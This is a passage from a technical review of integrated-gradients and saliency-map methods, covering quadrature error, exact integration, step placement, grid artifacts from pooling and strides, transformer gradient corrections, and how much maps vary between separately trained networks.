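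$$\text{gap}=\Big|\sum_i e_i\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i|e_i|$$

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, accordingly describe the gap as a lower bound on the true error. The two-pixel function $F=\min\!\big(\tfrac{10a}{3},\,1+5(a-b)\big)$ from the discussion of saturation shows the difference. Its gradient along the path is $(10/3,0)$ up to $\alpha=0.3$ and $(5,-5)$ afterwards. Five left-sum steps take two samples before the kink and three after it:

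$$\begin{aligned}
\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_a&=\tfrac15\big(2\times\tfrac{10}{3}+3\times5\big)=4.33\\
\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_b&=\tfrac15\big(2\times0+3\times(-5)\big)=-3
\end{aligned}$$

The exact attributions are $(4.5,-3.5)$, so the errors are −0.17 and 0.50. The gap is 0.33, while the total pixel error is 0.67.

The gap can also be zero for a badly wrong map. For $a^2-b^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are $(1,-1)$, but a right sum with a single step gives $(2,-2)$. Both sum to zero, the correct total. In general, the component of the gradient orthogonal to the path contributes nothing to the summed attributions at any sampled point, so the gap doesn't measure how accurately that component was integrated.

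A large relative gap, however, doesn't always mean the map is inaccurate. In the example with $F$, the gap is 33% of the change in output. But the absolute values of the attributions sum to 8, so the pixel errors amount to only 8% of that total. Dividing by the change in output exaggerates the error when large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel.

*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) adds a stricter check. It doubles the Gauss-Legendre points from 16 to 32 and compares the attributions entry by entry. If the total absolute change exceeds about 0.1% of the map's total size, it continues to 64 or 128 points. For $a^2-b^2$, right sums with 10 and 20 steps give $(1.1,-1.1)$ and $(1.05,-1.05)$. The change is 4.8% of the map's size, so this check finds an error that the completeness gap misses.

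Doubling the number of steps can also fail to reveal the error. For the rippled pixel with grey level 240, left sums with 25 and 50 steps give 9.0 and 8.9, but the exact value is 1.9, because both sums sample near the crests of the same wave. A user who accepts a change of 1% would wrongly conclude that the attribution had converged.

Some methods produce attributions that add up to the total change in output, whatever the number of steps. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its layers, does this by distributing the measured change in output at each step instead of the change that the gradient predicts. IDGI does the same for pixels. The individual attributions can still be wrong when there are too few steps. For $a+b^2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, IDGI gives $(2,0)$ with one step but converges to about $(0.96,1.04)$ as the number of steps grows.

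Singhi and Kumari found that IDGI's quality depends more on the number of steps than IG's does. On InceptionV3, raising the number of steps from 8 to 128 improved IDGI's insertion score by 0.224, to 0.419, but improved IG's by only 0.024. Users can't detect IDGI's poor score at 8 steps from the completeness gap, because IDGI's gap is zero by construction.

### Exact integration

Measuring the true pixel error requires the exact integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute it for networks made of linear pieces. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every kink along the path by working through the network one layer at a time:

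1. Start with the whole path as one piece. Convolutions and other layers that only multiply and add keep a straight line straight, so they create no kinks.
2. At a ReLU layer, the input of each unit changes linearly along a piece, from $q$ to $r$. If it changes sign, split the piece at the fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of its length.
3. At a max-pooling layer, split the piece wherever a different value becomes the largest.
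4. Pass the pieces to the next layer and repeat.

The gradient is constant within a finished piece because no unit switches there. Multiplying the gradient at the middle of a piece by each pixel's change across it gives that piece's exact contribution. For $f$, the input of the ReLU unit goes from 1 to −1, so the split is at $-1/(-1-1)=0.5$, and two gradients, one from each piece, give the exact attribution of 1.

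Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to check the usual advice on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. For every test image, they increased the number of left-sum steps until the attributions approximately matched the change in output, then compared the map with the exact one. They also counted the samples each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact map:

| Network | Error at the usual stopping point | Gradients for the exact map | Left | Right | Trapezoidal |
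|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

Maps that passed the completeness check were therefore wrong by a quarter to almost a half on average. This may be partly because some passed by luck. Sotoudeh and Thakur found images for which five samples gave a very accurate result but four or six gave a very poor one, so a rule that stops at the first good total can stop at a sample count that happens to work. For the sample counts in the table, they required the error to stay within 5% for up to five further samples. They left out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so the averages understate how many samples the hardest images need.

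The trapezoidal rule needed 20% to 40% fewer samples per image on average, and they recommend it over the left sum. But in every network it was less accurate than the left and right sums for some images, as we would expect when the gradient has jumps.

The gradient of the large network jumps thousands of times along an average path, yet about 220 trapezoidal samples usually bring the error down to 5%. Most of the jumps must therefore be small or cancel one another, so their number alone doesn't reliably predict how many steps a map needs.

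ExactLine requires a piecewise-linear network. Swain and Singhi note that this excludes networks with attention or layer normalisation, such as vision transformers. They also list InceptionV3 and ResNet as unsuitable, but the standard versions use ReLU and batch normalisation, which ExactLine handles. For these two networks, the obstacle is more likely to be the number of gradients ExactLine needs. Even in a piecewise-linear network, one gradient per linear piece gives the exact map for a logit but not for a probability, because softmax is curved.

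Feng and colleagues obtain exact integrals by changing the network instead. They replace the ReLU units in graph neural networks with the polynomial $z+\theta z^2$. Each layer can double the degree, so with four layers the output has degree at most 16 and its derivatives at most 15. Eight Gauss-Legendre points then integrate these derivatives exactly, apart from rounding. On five datasets, accuracy differed from that of a standard network by less than one percentage point, and it rose on one.

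### Placing the steps

For networks that don't allow exact integration, researchers have tried to choose better positions for a limited number of steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* explains that sampling the same path at different positions doesn't change the exact integral, so any difference in the map is numerical error. Weighted methods, such as Kamalov and colleagues' path-sampled IG and ERIG, from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, instead change the quantity they compute, so a cleaner map from one of them isn't evidence of better integration.

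In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) concentrate steps where the class probability changes. They divide the path into a few equal intervals, measure the change in probability across each, and distribute the steps in proportion to the square root of that change. On InceptionV3, this reduced the steps needed by a factor of 2.7 for a completeness gap of 0.02 and by 3.6 for a gap of 0.005. The extra measurements added at most 3.2% to the running time.

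These savings may not carry over to the accuracy of single pixels. The method assigns fewer steps to stretches where the output is level, which is where the completeness gap is least useful for detecting errors. Suppose we split the path of $F$ into four intervals. The output doesn't change in the last two, so the formula gives them no steps. Leaving them out would change the attributions from $(4.5,-3.5)$ to $(2,-1)$, which still sum to exactly 1. A practical implementation can avoid this by keeping at least one step in every interval, but the example shows why a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a better approximation.

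RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, places steps according to changes in the gradient itself. Let $h_i(\alpha)$ be the derivative for pixel $i$ multiplied by the pixel's change along the path. A left sum treats $h_i$ as constant within each step, so its error is approximately at most

$$\frac12\sum_k\big|h_i'(\alpha_k)\big|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2$$

The method estimates the average of $|h_i'|$ over all pixels from 200 images, with 128 samples each, then searches for the step positions that minimise the bound on integration error. With many steps, the best density of steps is proportional to the square root of $|h_i'|$. If the gradient changes 100 times as fast on one stretch of the path, the steps there should be ten times as close together.

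The user computes these positions once per network and reuses them, because the $|h_i'|$ curves look similar for different images. For ordinary IG, the gradient changes fastest around $\alpha=0.1$, where the darkened photograph becomes recognisable to the network. For Blur IG, this happens around $\alpha=0.8$.

Swain and Singhi tested RiemannOpt on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3. The table gives the completeness gap relative to the change in output, so 0 is best:

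| Samples | IG | IG with RiemannOpt | Blur IG | Blur IG with RiemannOpt | Guided IG | Guided IG with RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 | 0.786 | 0.666 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 | 0.788 | 0.731 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 | 0.725 | 0.711 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

RiemannOpt helps most when few samples are used. With 16 samples, it makes Blur IG about as accurate by this measure as it normally is with 64. For ordinary IG, the benefit has almost disappeared by 128 samples, and the average gap is still slightly above the recommended 5%. RiemannOpt also improved insertion scores by up to 20%.

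### Why Guided IG converges so slowly

The table shows that Guided IG's attributions miss the required total by 61% of the change in output, even with 128 samples. Completeness holds for the exact path integral, but the usual computation can be far from it. Swain and Singhi suggest that RiemannOpt helps so little here because Guided IG's path changes with the number and position of the samples.

Guided IG's greedy rule may also contribute, because it picks pixels whose derivatives are small at the start of a step and misses any growth during the step. With two steps on $F$, it first moves pixel $b$ from 0 to 1. The derivative at the start of this step is 0, so $b$ gets no attribution, even though the output falls from 0 to −4. Pixel $a$ then moves from 0 to 1 with a derivative of 5, giving attributions of $(5,0)$, which sum to 5 instead of 1. With very small steps, Guided IG gives $(5,-4)$.

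This complicates comparisons between Guided IG and other methods. At 128 samples, an insertion score for Guided IG reflects the coarse procedure more than the path integral meant to justify it. A map may look clean partly because the coarse steps leave out some contributions, as with pixel $b$.

### How many steps each input needs

A fixed number of steps wastes computation on some inputs and is too small for others. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) studied language models in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* and recommended choosing the number separately for each input. Their Japanese-language paper, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, reports that the usual way of setting the number gives too many steps for more than half of the inputs and too few for some of the rest.

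*XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, follows a similar approach. Its final calculation used 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every input. That count excludes the earlier calculations and checks. The loss of accuracy is unknown because there was no full run at 2,048 points for comparison.

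Random sampling is another way to save computation. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which applies IG to a network's weights instead of its inputs, starts with the trapezoidal rule but evaluates only a random selection of its inner points. The sampling error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so it shrinks more slowly than the error from evenly spaced steps. For $f$, 50 independent random positions give a typical error of 0.14, while 50 left-sum steps give an error of at most 0.04.

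### What remains after convergence

Adding steps to IG reduces quadrature error but improves the maps only slightly, which suggests that this error does not cause most of their noise. For ordinary IG on InceptionV3, increasing the number of samples from 32 to 128 cuts the average relative gap from 0.374 to 0.066, but Singhi and Kumari measured a rise in the insertion score from only 0.129 to 0.135. Over the same range, the score rose from 0.048 to 0.049 on VGG16 and from 0.176 to 0.197 on ResNet152V2, the largest gain among these deeper networks.

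Feng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they know the exact integral. They applied exact IG and ordinary IG with 50 points to the same polynomial networks. The two methods scored almost identically on tests that removed or kept the top-ranked nodes, so eliminating the quadrature error brought no visible benefit. However, their networks are smooth and work on graphs, so the result is only indirect evidence about ReLU networks and images.

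Both comparisons use tests that depend mainly on which features rank highest, so a map could lose some of its fine speckle without changing the scores much. Swain and Singhi report less noise around a spoonbill in a photograph after they improved the sampling, but they judged this by eye. A more direct test would compare the high-frequency content of IG maps at, for example, 50, 200 and 2,000 steps.

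The maps of Miglani and colleagues still looked noisy with 200 steps, and in most of their comparisons the plateau contributed more to the maps than the rise did. Some quadrature error may remain at 200 steps, but exact integration wouldn't remove the plateau's contribution. For $F$, numerical error reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels, from $(4.5,-3.5)$ in the exact map to $(4.33,-3)$ in the five-step map.

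Adding steps also does not remove the effect of ripples at right angles to the path, such as the term $0.005\sin(1000(a-b))$ from the discussion of saturation. Their derivatives are constant along the path, so one step integrates them exactly and a thousand steps give the same strong contrast.

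## Pooling, striding and training randomness

Layers that shrink the image can distribute the gradient unevenly over neighbouring pixels, which leaves a fine grid in the map. Better integration can't remove this grid because it is in every gradient. Randomness in training can also give two equally accurate networks very different maps of the same photograph.

### How pooling and strides leave a grid

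Image networks reduce the resolution of their internal images several times on the way to the class score. Max-pooling divides an image into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each, while average pooling keeps the mean. Consider a 4 × 4 image with 2 × 2 windows:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8&0.4&0.3\\0.5&0.6&0.1&0.7\\0.9&0.3&0.6&0.5\\0.4&0.2&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

If the score is the sum of the four pooled values, it is 3.2 with max-pooling and 1.875 with average pooling. The gradient maps are

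$$\nabla S_{\max}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla S_{\text{avg}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

With max-pooling, a slight change to any pixel except the largest in its window has no effect, so the gradient goes to one pixel per window. The max-pooling map therefore consists of isolated dots, while the other map is even, although the entries of each sum to 4. The dots are exact derivatives, but they hold only for small changes. In the top left window, for example, the pixel with value 0.6 becomes the largest and receives the gradient once it brightens by more than 0.2.

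If brightness rises steadily towards the lower right, the largest value is always in the lower right corner of each pooling window, so the nonzero derivatives form a regular grid. Five max-pooling layers in a row would leave one nonzero pixel in 1,024. Real networks have convolutions between these layers, which spread each derivative over several neighbours.

A convolution with a stride of 2, which moves its filter two pixels at a time, can leave a grid without selecting any maximum. In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 filter, the checkered pattern came from one negative weight. A 3 × 3 filter leaves a pattern even if all nine weights are 1, because it covers some pixels more often than others. Along a row, the middle weight lands on every second pixel, and both outer weights land on the pixels in between. If the score is the sum of all outputs, the gradient away from the edges repeats the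 block

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

### Tracing the pattern through the layers

Muzellec and colleagues first compared the average Fourier spectra of different kinds of saliency map. Gradient-based maps had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that mask parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only in the last layers and enlarges the resulting small map, fell in between. This comparison alone doesn't show that the gradient causes the extra high-frequency power. Occlusion, one of the masking methods, gives every pixel in a masked region the same score, so its maps are smooth by construction.

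They then followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, from the class score to the image. The gradient had no strong high-frequency pattern in the last block of layers. Checkered patterns appeared after the gradient crossed a layer that shrinks the image. The slope of the spectrum stayed roughly constant within each block and jumped at the pooling layers between blocks.

The size of these jumps is hard to interpret because the gradient also changes resolution there. Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing slopes between blocks. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem. An untrained ResNet50 followed nearly the same trend as the trained one, so the pattern can't come mainly from what the network learned. Gradients from a version with average pooling had much less high-frequency content.

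For that version, Muzellec and colleagues replaced both the strided convolutions and the max-pooling, so the ResNet50 test can't separate the two causes. VGG16 is a cleaner test because all its convolutions move one pixel at a time. There, max-pooling raised the high-frequency power of the gradient, and average pooling lowered it below the level at the convolutions. Average pooling gives every pixel in a window the same derivative. With 2 × 2 windows, this exactly cancels the finest possible wave, which alternates from one pixel to the next.

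In VGG16's max-pooling layers, a stride of 1 produced less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 produced about the same amount as a stride of 2. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 still sends each window's gradient to a single pixel, but the windows overlap. Selecting the maximum therefore can't explain the whole effect, and the stride must contribute.

### Filtering the gradient

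If the high frequencies come from the architecture, perhaps a user can discard them. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with the first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the gradient to predict the score after a small change $\delta$ in the image:

$$S_c(x+\delta)\approx S_c(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla S_c(x)$$

They removed the high frequencies from the gradient and measured how much worse the prediction became. The error stayed close to the error with the full gradient and well below the error with a shuffled gradient, random noise or zeros. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative.

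This conclusion depends on the choice of $\delta$, because a test with smooth changes can't detect the loss of fine detail. In the 4 × 4 example, filtering out everything except the average changes the max-pooling map to 0.25 at every pixel. If the whole image brightens by 0.01, both maps correctly predict a rise of 0.04. If only the brightest pixel in the top left window brightens by 0.01, the original map correctly predicts a rise of 0.01, but the filtered map predicts 0.0025.

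Muzellec and colleagues built FORGrad on this idea. It removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each network and saliency method, they chose the cut-off that maximised faithfulness (the insertion score minus the deletion score) on 1,280 ImageNet images. For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. The table gives results for ResNet50 on 1,280 other images. Sensitivity is the distance between an image's map and the map of a noisy copy, so lower is better.

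| Method | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Averaged squared gradients | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

SmoothGrad gained the most from filtering, even though it already averages over noisy copies. This may be because a strided filter covers pixels unevenly, which affects the same pixels in every copy, so averaging can't remove the effect. Filtering the map adds almost no computing time. Filtered gradient maps for 100 images took 0.89 seconds, compared with 626 seconds for RISE, the most faithful masking method, with a faithfulness score of 0.41.

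The faithfulness gains are partly due to the search procedure, which picks the cut-off that maximises the same score and always includes no filtering as an option. But smoothness alone doesn't produce a good score. Smooth blobs at random positions scored −0.018, the same pixels scattered at random scored 0.041, and the unfiltered gradient map scored 0.189.

A recent comparison of attribution methods, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), includes FORGrad and repeats the pooling explanation, calling it likely.

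### Repairing strided convolutions

Filtering removes fine detail whatever its source. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, instead changed the strided convolutions that cause the checkered pattern. They tried three remedies:

- The backward fix leaves the network's predictions alone. It shifts each strided layer's gradient by one pixel to the side, down and diagonally, then averages the three shifted copies with the original.
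- The forward fix runs the layer on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs, which changes the predictions.
- The surrogate replaces the strided layer with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth reduction in size between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, the backward fix gives every pixel $(1+1+1-1)/4=0.5$, so the checkered pattern disappears. For the repeating block of 1, 2, 2 and 4, it gives every pixel 2.25.

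Herdt and colleagues measured speckle by total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels, after scaling every map to the same average size. They computed the maps at hidden layers rather than at the input, and left each network's first strided layer unchanged. The next table shows ImageNet classification accuracy and the reduction in total variation for gradient maps, averaged over layers.

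| Network | Surrogate | Backward fix | Forward fix | Accuracy: original, surrogate, forward fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 73.3%, 73.1%, 53.3% |
| ResNet50 | 8.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% | 76.2%, 76.1%, 73.0% |

For IG maps, the repair reduced the variation by averages of 8.6%, 12.2% and 15.7% over four networks, so most of it remained. In the ResNet34 examples, the checkered pattern was strong at hidden layers, but the input maps looked smooth. Strided convolutions may therefore explain less of the speckle in ordinary saliency maps than in hidden-layer maps.

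The repaired maps also did worse on deletion tests. With DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline, the surrogate's deletion score was 11.8% higher (worse) than the original network's, although its insertion score improved by 2.14%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may depend on fewer pixels because its strides make some pixels count more than others. In that case, the grid partly reflects how the network uses its input.

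### Gradients in vision transformers

Filtering helped less on a vision transformer (ViT). Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's smoother gradients and lack of max-pooling and striding, although the first layer of a standard ViT does have a stride. That layer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by the same weights, which is a convolution with a stride of 16. A pattern in these weights can therefore recur in the gradient every 16 pixels.

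Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace grid-like patterns in ViT maps to this patch layer and to attention, the mechanism that mixes information between patches. They also blame a second effect. Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by factors that themselves depend on the input, such as attention weights. With a single number, such a layer has the form $f(x)=x\,\phi(x)$, and its derivative has two parts:

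$$f'(x)=\phi(x)+x\,\phi'(x)$$

The first part is the factor that the layer applied. The second reflects how the factor would change with the input, and it can be much larger. For $\phi(x)=2+0.01\sin(1000x)$ near $x=1$, the first part stays between 1.99 and 2.01 while the second varies between −10 and 10. In a ReLU unit, the factor is constant at 0 or 1 on either side of the kink, so the second part is zero there.

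DAVE drops the second part. It then makes several copies of the image, each slightly rotated, shifted and flipped, with added noise. It computes a map for each copy and reverses the movement in each map before averaging them. Patterns tied to the patch grid end up in different places and fade in the average, while those tied to the object line up across the maps.

Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps by arranging four photographs of different classes in a square and measuring what share of the positive attribution fell on the correct one. A map that spread attribution evenly would score 25%. On ViT-B, gradient times input scored 32.7%, SmoothGrad 34.3%, IG 39.9% and DAVE 60.2%. SmoothGrad's small gain over gradient times input suggests that averaging over noisy copies isn't enough. These figures don't separate the effects of DAVE's steps.

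*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) drops nearly the same terms, but does so to make gradient times value, summed over the inputs and all bias terms, equal the output. ReLU networks already satisfy this rule, but transformers break it, most seriously through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalisation turns both $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$ into $(1,-1)$. Since scaling the input has no effect, gradient times input sums to zero for each output, even though the outputs are 1 and −1. If the backward pass treats the standard deviation as a constant, the sums are 1 and −1, matching the outputs.

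Layer normalisation also causes problems for IG. On a path from zero to $(3,1)$, the output reaches $(1,-1)$ almost immediately and stays there, so evenly spaced steps can miss the entire change. Mehri and colleagues prove that a fixed number of steps can't rule out such errors. Across seven transformers, IG with 50 steps missed its required sum by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input.

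They tested their corrections by hiding the top-ranked parts of each image first, with a score for which higher is better. Averaged over the seven networks, gradient times input rose from 30.7 to 45.1, while a random ranking scored 25.4. On one network, EVA2-S, they also switched off individual corrections for a method that sums gradient times value over all layers:

| Corrections applied | Score |
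|---|---|
| None | 48.0 |
| All | 71.7 |
| All except layer normalisation | 49.9 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except smooth activation functions | 71.6 |

Layer normalisation accounts for most of the gain, and smooth activations hardly matter. On a set of X-ray images, the correction lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6, although Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal.

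Both methods can miss some of an input's influence. In $F=qv$, $q$ sets an attention weight and $v$ is the value it multiplies. At $(q,v)=(1,1)$, the gradient is $(1,1)$, but holding the weight constant gives $(0,1)$, so a pixel that affects only the attention weight gets zero attribution.

These tests measure where the attribution falls, not how speckled it is. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measured expected frequency and found a less speckled gradient map for ViT-B16 than for ResNet50, so misplaced attribution may be the larger problem in transformers. However, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, show a fine texture aligned with those windows. This is a visual observation, not a measurement.

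### Networks that differ only by chance

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset and computed the signal-to-noise ratio for several kinds of map. When the ratio is below 1, the spread between networks is larger than the average map. In this table, SmoothGrad means IG maps averaged over noisy copies of the image.

| Map | CIFAR-10: VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet101 |
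|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.44, 0.56, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.44 |
| IG | 0.61, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63, 0.79, 0.88 | 0.72, 0.68, 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82, 1.59, 1.37 | 1.37, 2.36, 3.17 |

IG was more consistent than the gradient map in every case, but its ratio never reached 1. Adding SmoothGrad raised the ratio on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered it on Imagenette, with the largest drop for ResNet101. A map can therefore look smooth and still depend heavily on chance in training. The SmoothGrad ratios come from only 50 images per setting, so small differences mean little. Only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1, but its maps are much coarser.

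Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, as it would if the network averaged over independent paths, and fell with more layers. Adding a nonlinearity caused the largest drop, and ReLU and max-pooling had similar effects. Smoother activation functions didn't seem to help, since VGG19 networks trained on Imagenette with softplus instead of ReLU gave qualitatively similar results. Kinks like ReLU's may therefore make one network's map more speckled without explaining why maps differ between networks.

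The randomness comes partly from the starting weights and partly from the order of the training images. When all networks shared the same starting weights, the ratio for ResNet18 rose from 0.694 to 0.830, so image order alone can produce large differences.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Let the average map over all networks have a squared norm of 1. A ratio of 0.694 then implies a total variance of $1/0.694^2\approx2.08$. If the starting weights contribute $B$ to this variance, networks with a shared start keep a variance of $2.08-B$, while their average map has a squared norm of about $1+B$, because it contains the pattern of that start. Therefore

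$$\frac{1+B}{2.08-B}=0.830^2\approx0.689$$

This gives $B\approx0.25$, about 12% of the variance. The estimate treats ratios averaged over many images as if they came from a single image, but it suggests that the starting weights matter less than the rest of training.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting weights, data order and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) one at a time, with 100 networks per setting. It compared attributions only between networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, different starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top-ranked features. On images, the three sources differed less, which fits the calculation above.

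Coarser measurements may be more reliable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by attribution and correlates the rankings of different models. For ResNet50 and InceptionV3, most of these correlations remained highly stable when the networks were retrained with different random seeds, although individual maps can vary.

### Averaging over networks or over noisy images

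Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt n$. For the ResNet18 gradient maps on Imagenette, averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2, but 30 training runs are impractical for large models.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, ask whether SmoothGrad can achieve some of this with a single network. They define a map's stability error as the largest expected change in the map when one training example is replaced by another. If $U$ is their upper bound for the gradient map, the bound for SmoothGrad is

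$$U\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)}$$

Here $K$ depends on the network's weights, $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The distance between the SmoothGrad map and the original gradient map is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $\Lambda$ depends on the weights. With $\beta c=1$, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the stability bound by 29% and doubles the bound on this distance.

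The stability error can shrink without the two networks' maps becoming more similar. Heavy smoothing flattens the score and shrinks its gradient, so the distance between two maps can fall because both are closer to zero. Ye and Farnia therefore also compared the 500 highest-ranked pixels, which don't depend on the map's scale. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. With added noise of 15% of the pixel range, the overlap, as a share of all pixels in either top 500, rose from 0.061 to 0.122 for gradient maps and from 0.085 to 0.163 for IG.

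For gradient maps, the two networks shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and 109 after, while two random selections would share about five. Even after smoothing, the networks disagreed about most of the top pixels. Between two different architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, smoothing raised the overlap but lowered the structural similarity of IG maps (a measure of how alike they look) from 0.268 to 0.242.

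### Noise about the data or about one network

Disagreement between networks doesn't show that any of their maps is wrong. The two earlier networks, with scores $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, were trained on data in which the two pixels are always equal. At $(0.5,0.5)$ both scores are 1. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the first network's score to 0 and leaves the second's at 1, which matches their maps, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$.

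The average map, $(1,1)$, is wrong for both networks, but it is the exact gradient of their average score, $x_1+x_2$, so it correctly explains the averaging ensemble. It also better reflects the data, in which both pixels are equally informative.

Woerl and colleagues found signs of both kinds of variation in real maps. Different networks seemed to use different features of the same class, and their maps had varying amounts of background noise. SHAP, an attribution method with a strong theoretical basis, had the lowest ratios, between 0.25 and 0.42. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that precisely identifies what each network uses may therefore show more of the differences between networks.

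Saliency maps from different networks can agree for reasons unrelated to the data. Networks with the same architecture have the same strides, so averaging their maps can leave the grid pattern caused by striding. The signal-to-noise ratio would then count this pattern as signal, even though an untrained network's map can have it too.

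## Whether a cleaner map is a more faithful one

Most remedies for speckle assume that it should be removed. But when Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, they raised the possibility that pixels scattered seemingly at random across the image may be central to the network's decision. If so, a cleaner map leaves out part of the explanation.

The hypothesis is that the scattered pixels in a gradient map matter to the output for this particular image. This is a stronger claim than that the map lists the derivatives correctly, which is always true apart from rounding error. A pixel can have a large derivative but contribute almost nothing to the output, and it can also contribute a lot without carrying any information about the correct label. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring one of these properties in an experiment and drawing conclusions about another.

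A network can use scattered pixels, as it did when Sturmfels and colleagues encoded the labels of digits in noise across the image. How much ordinary image classifiers do this is an open question.

### A random patch that still has a gradient

Kim and colleagues tried to refute the hypothesis with the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, in which the gradient map stayed nonzero on a corner patch of random values. The network reached 73.1% test accuracy, against 74.6% for the same design trained on unaltered images, so losing the corner reduced its accuracy only slightly. They inferred that the map was unfaithful, but didn't claim that all speckle comes from irrelevant features.

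A network can be sensitive to a patch without relying on it. Suppose each of the 64 pixels in the middle of the patch has a derivative of 0.05. Filling them with random values between 0 and 1 then shifts the logit by only about 0.12, because high and low values mostly cancel. If the winning class leads by 2, the patch almost never changes the prediction, even though every derivative is correct.

The network's design makes such sensitivity likely. Kim and colleagues ignored the outer ring of the patch because the first layer's 3 × 3 filters mix it with the picture. But after the four convolutions and two pooling layers, a unit responds to a region of 16 × 16 pixels, so nearly every unit that covers the patch also covers part of the picture. The filters also slide over the whole image, so one that detects edges on a truck detects them in the patch too.

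Kim and colleagues used the same patch for all images when they compared attribution methods. A patch that never changes acts like a constant, so training does little to make the network insensitive to it. The derivatives at the patch's pixels describe changes that never occurred in training.

The experiment therefore shows that a gradient map doesn't separate informative pixels from uninformative ones, but not that the map is inaccurate about the network. To test its accuracy directly, one could redraw the patch many times for one image and compare the logit's changes with those the derivatives predict.

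### Uninformative pixels that a network needs

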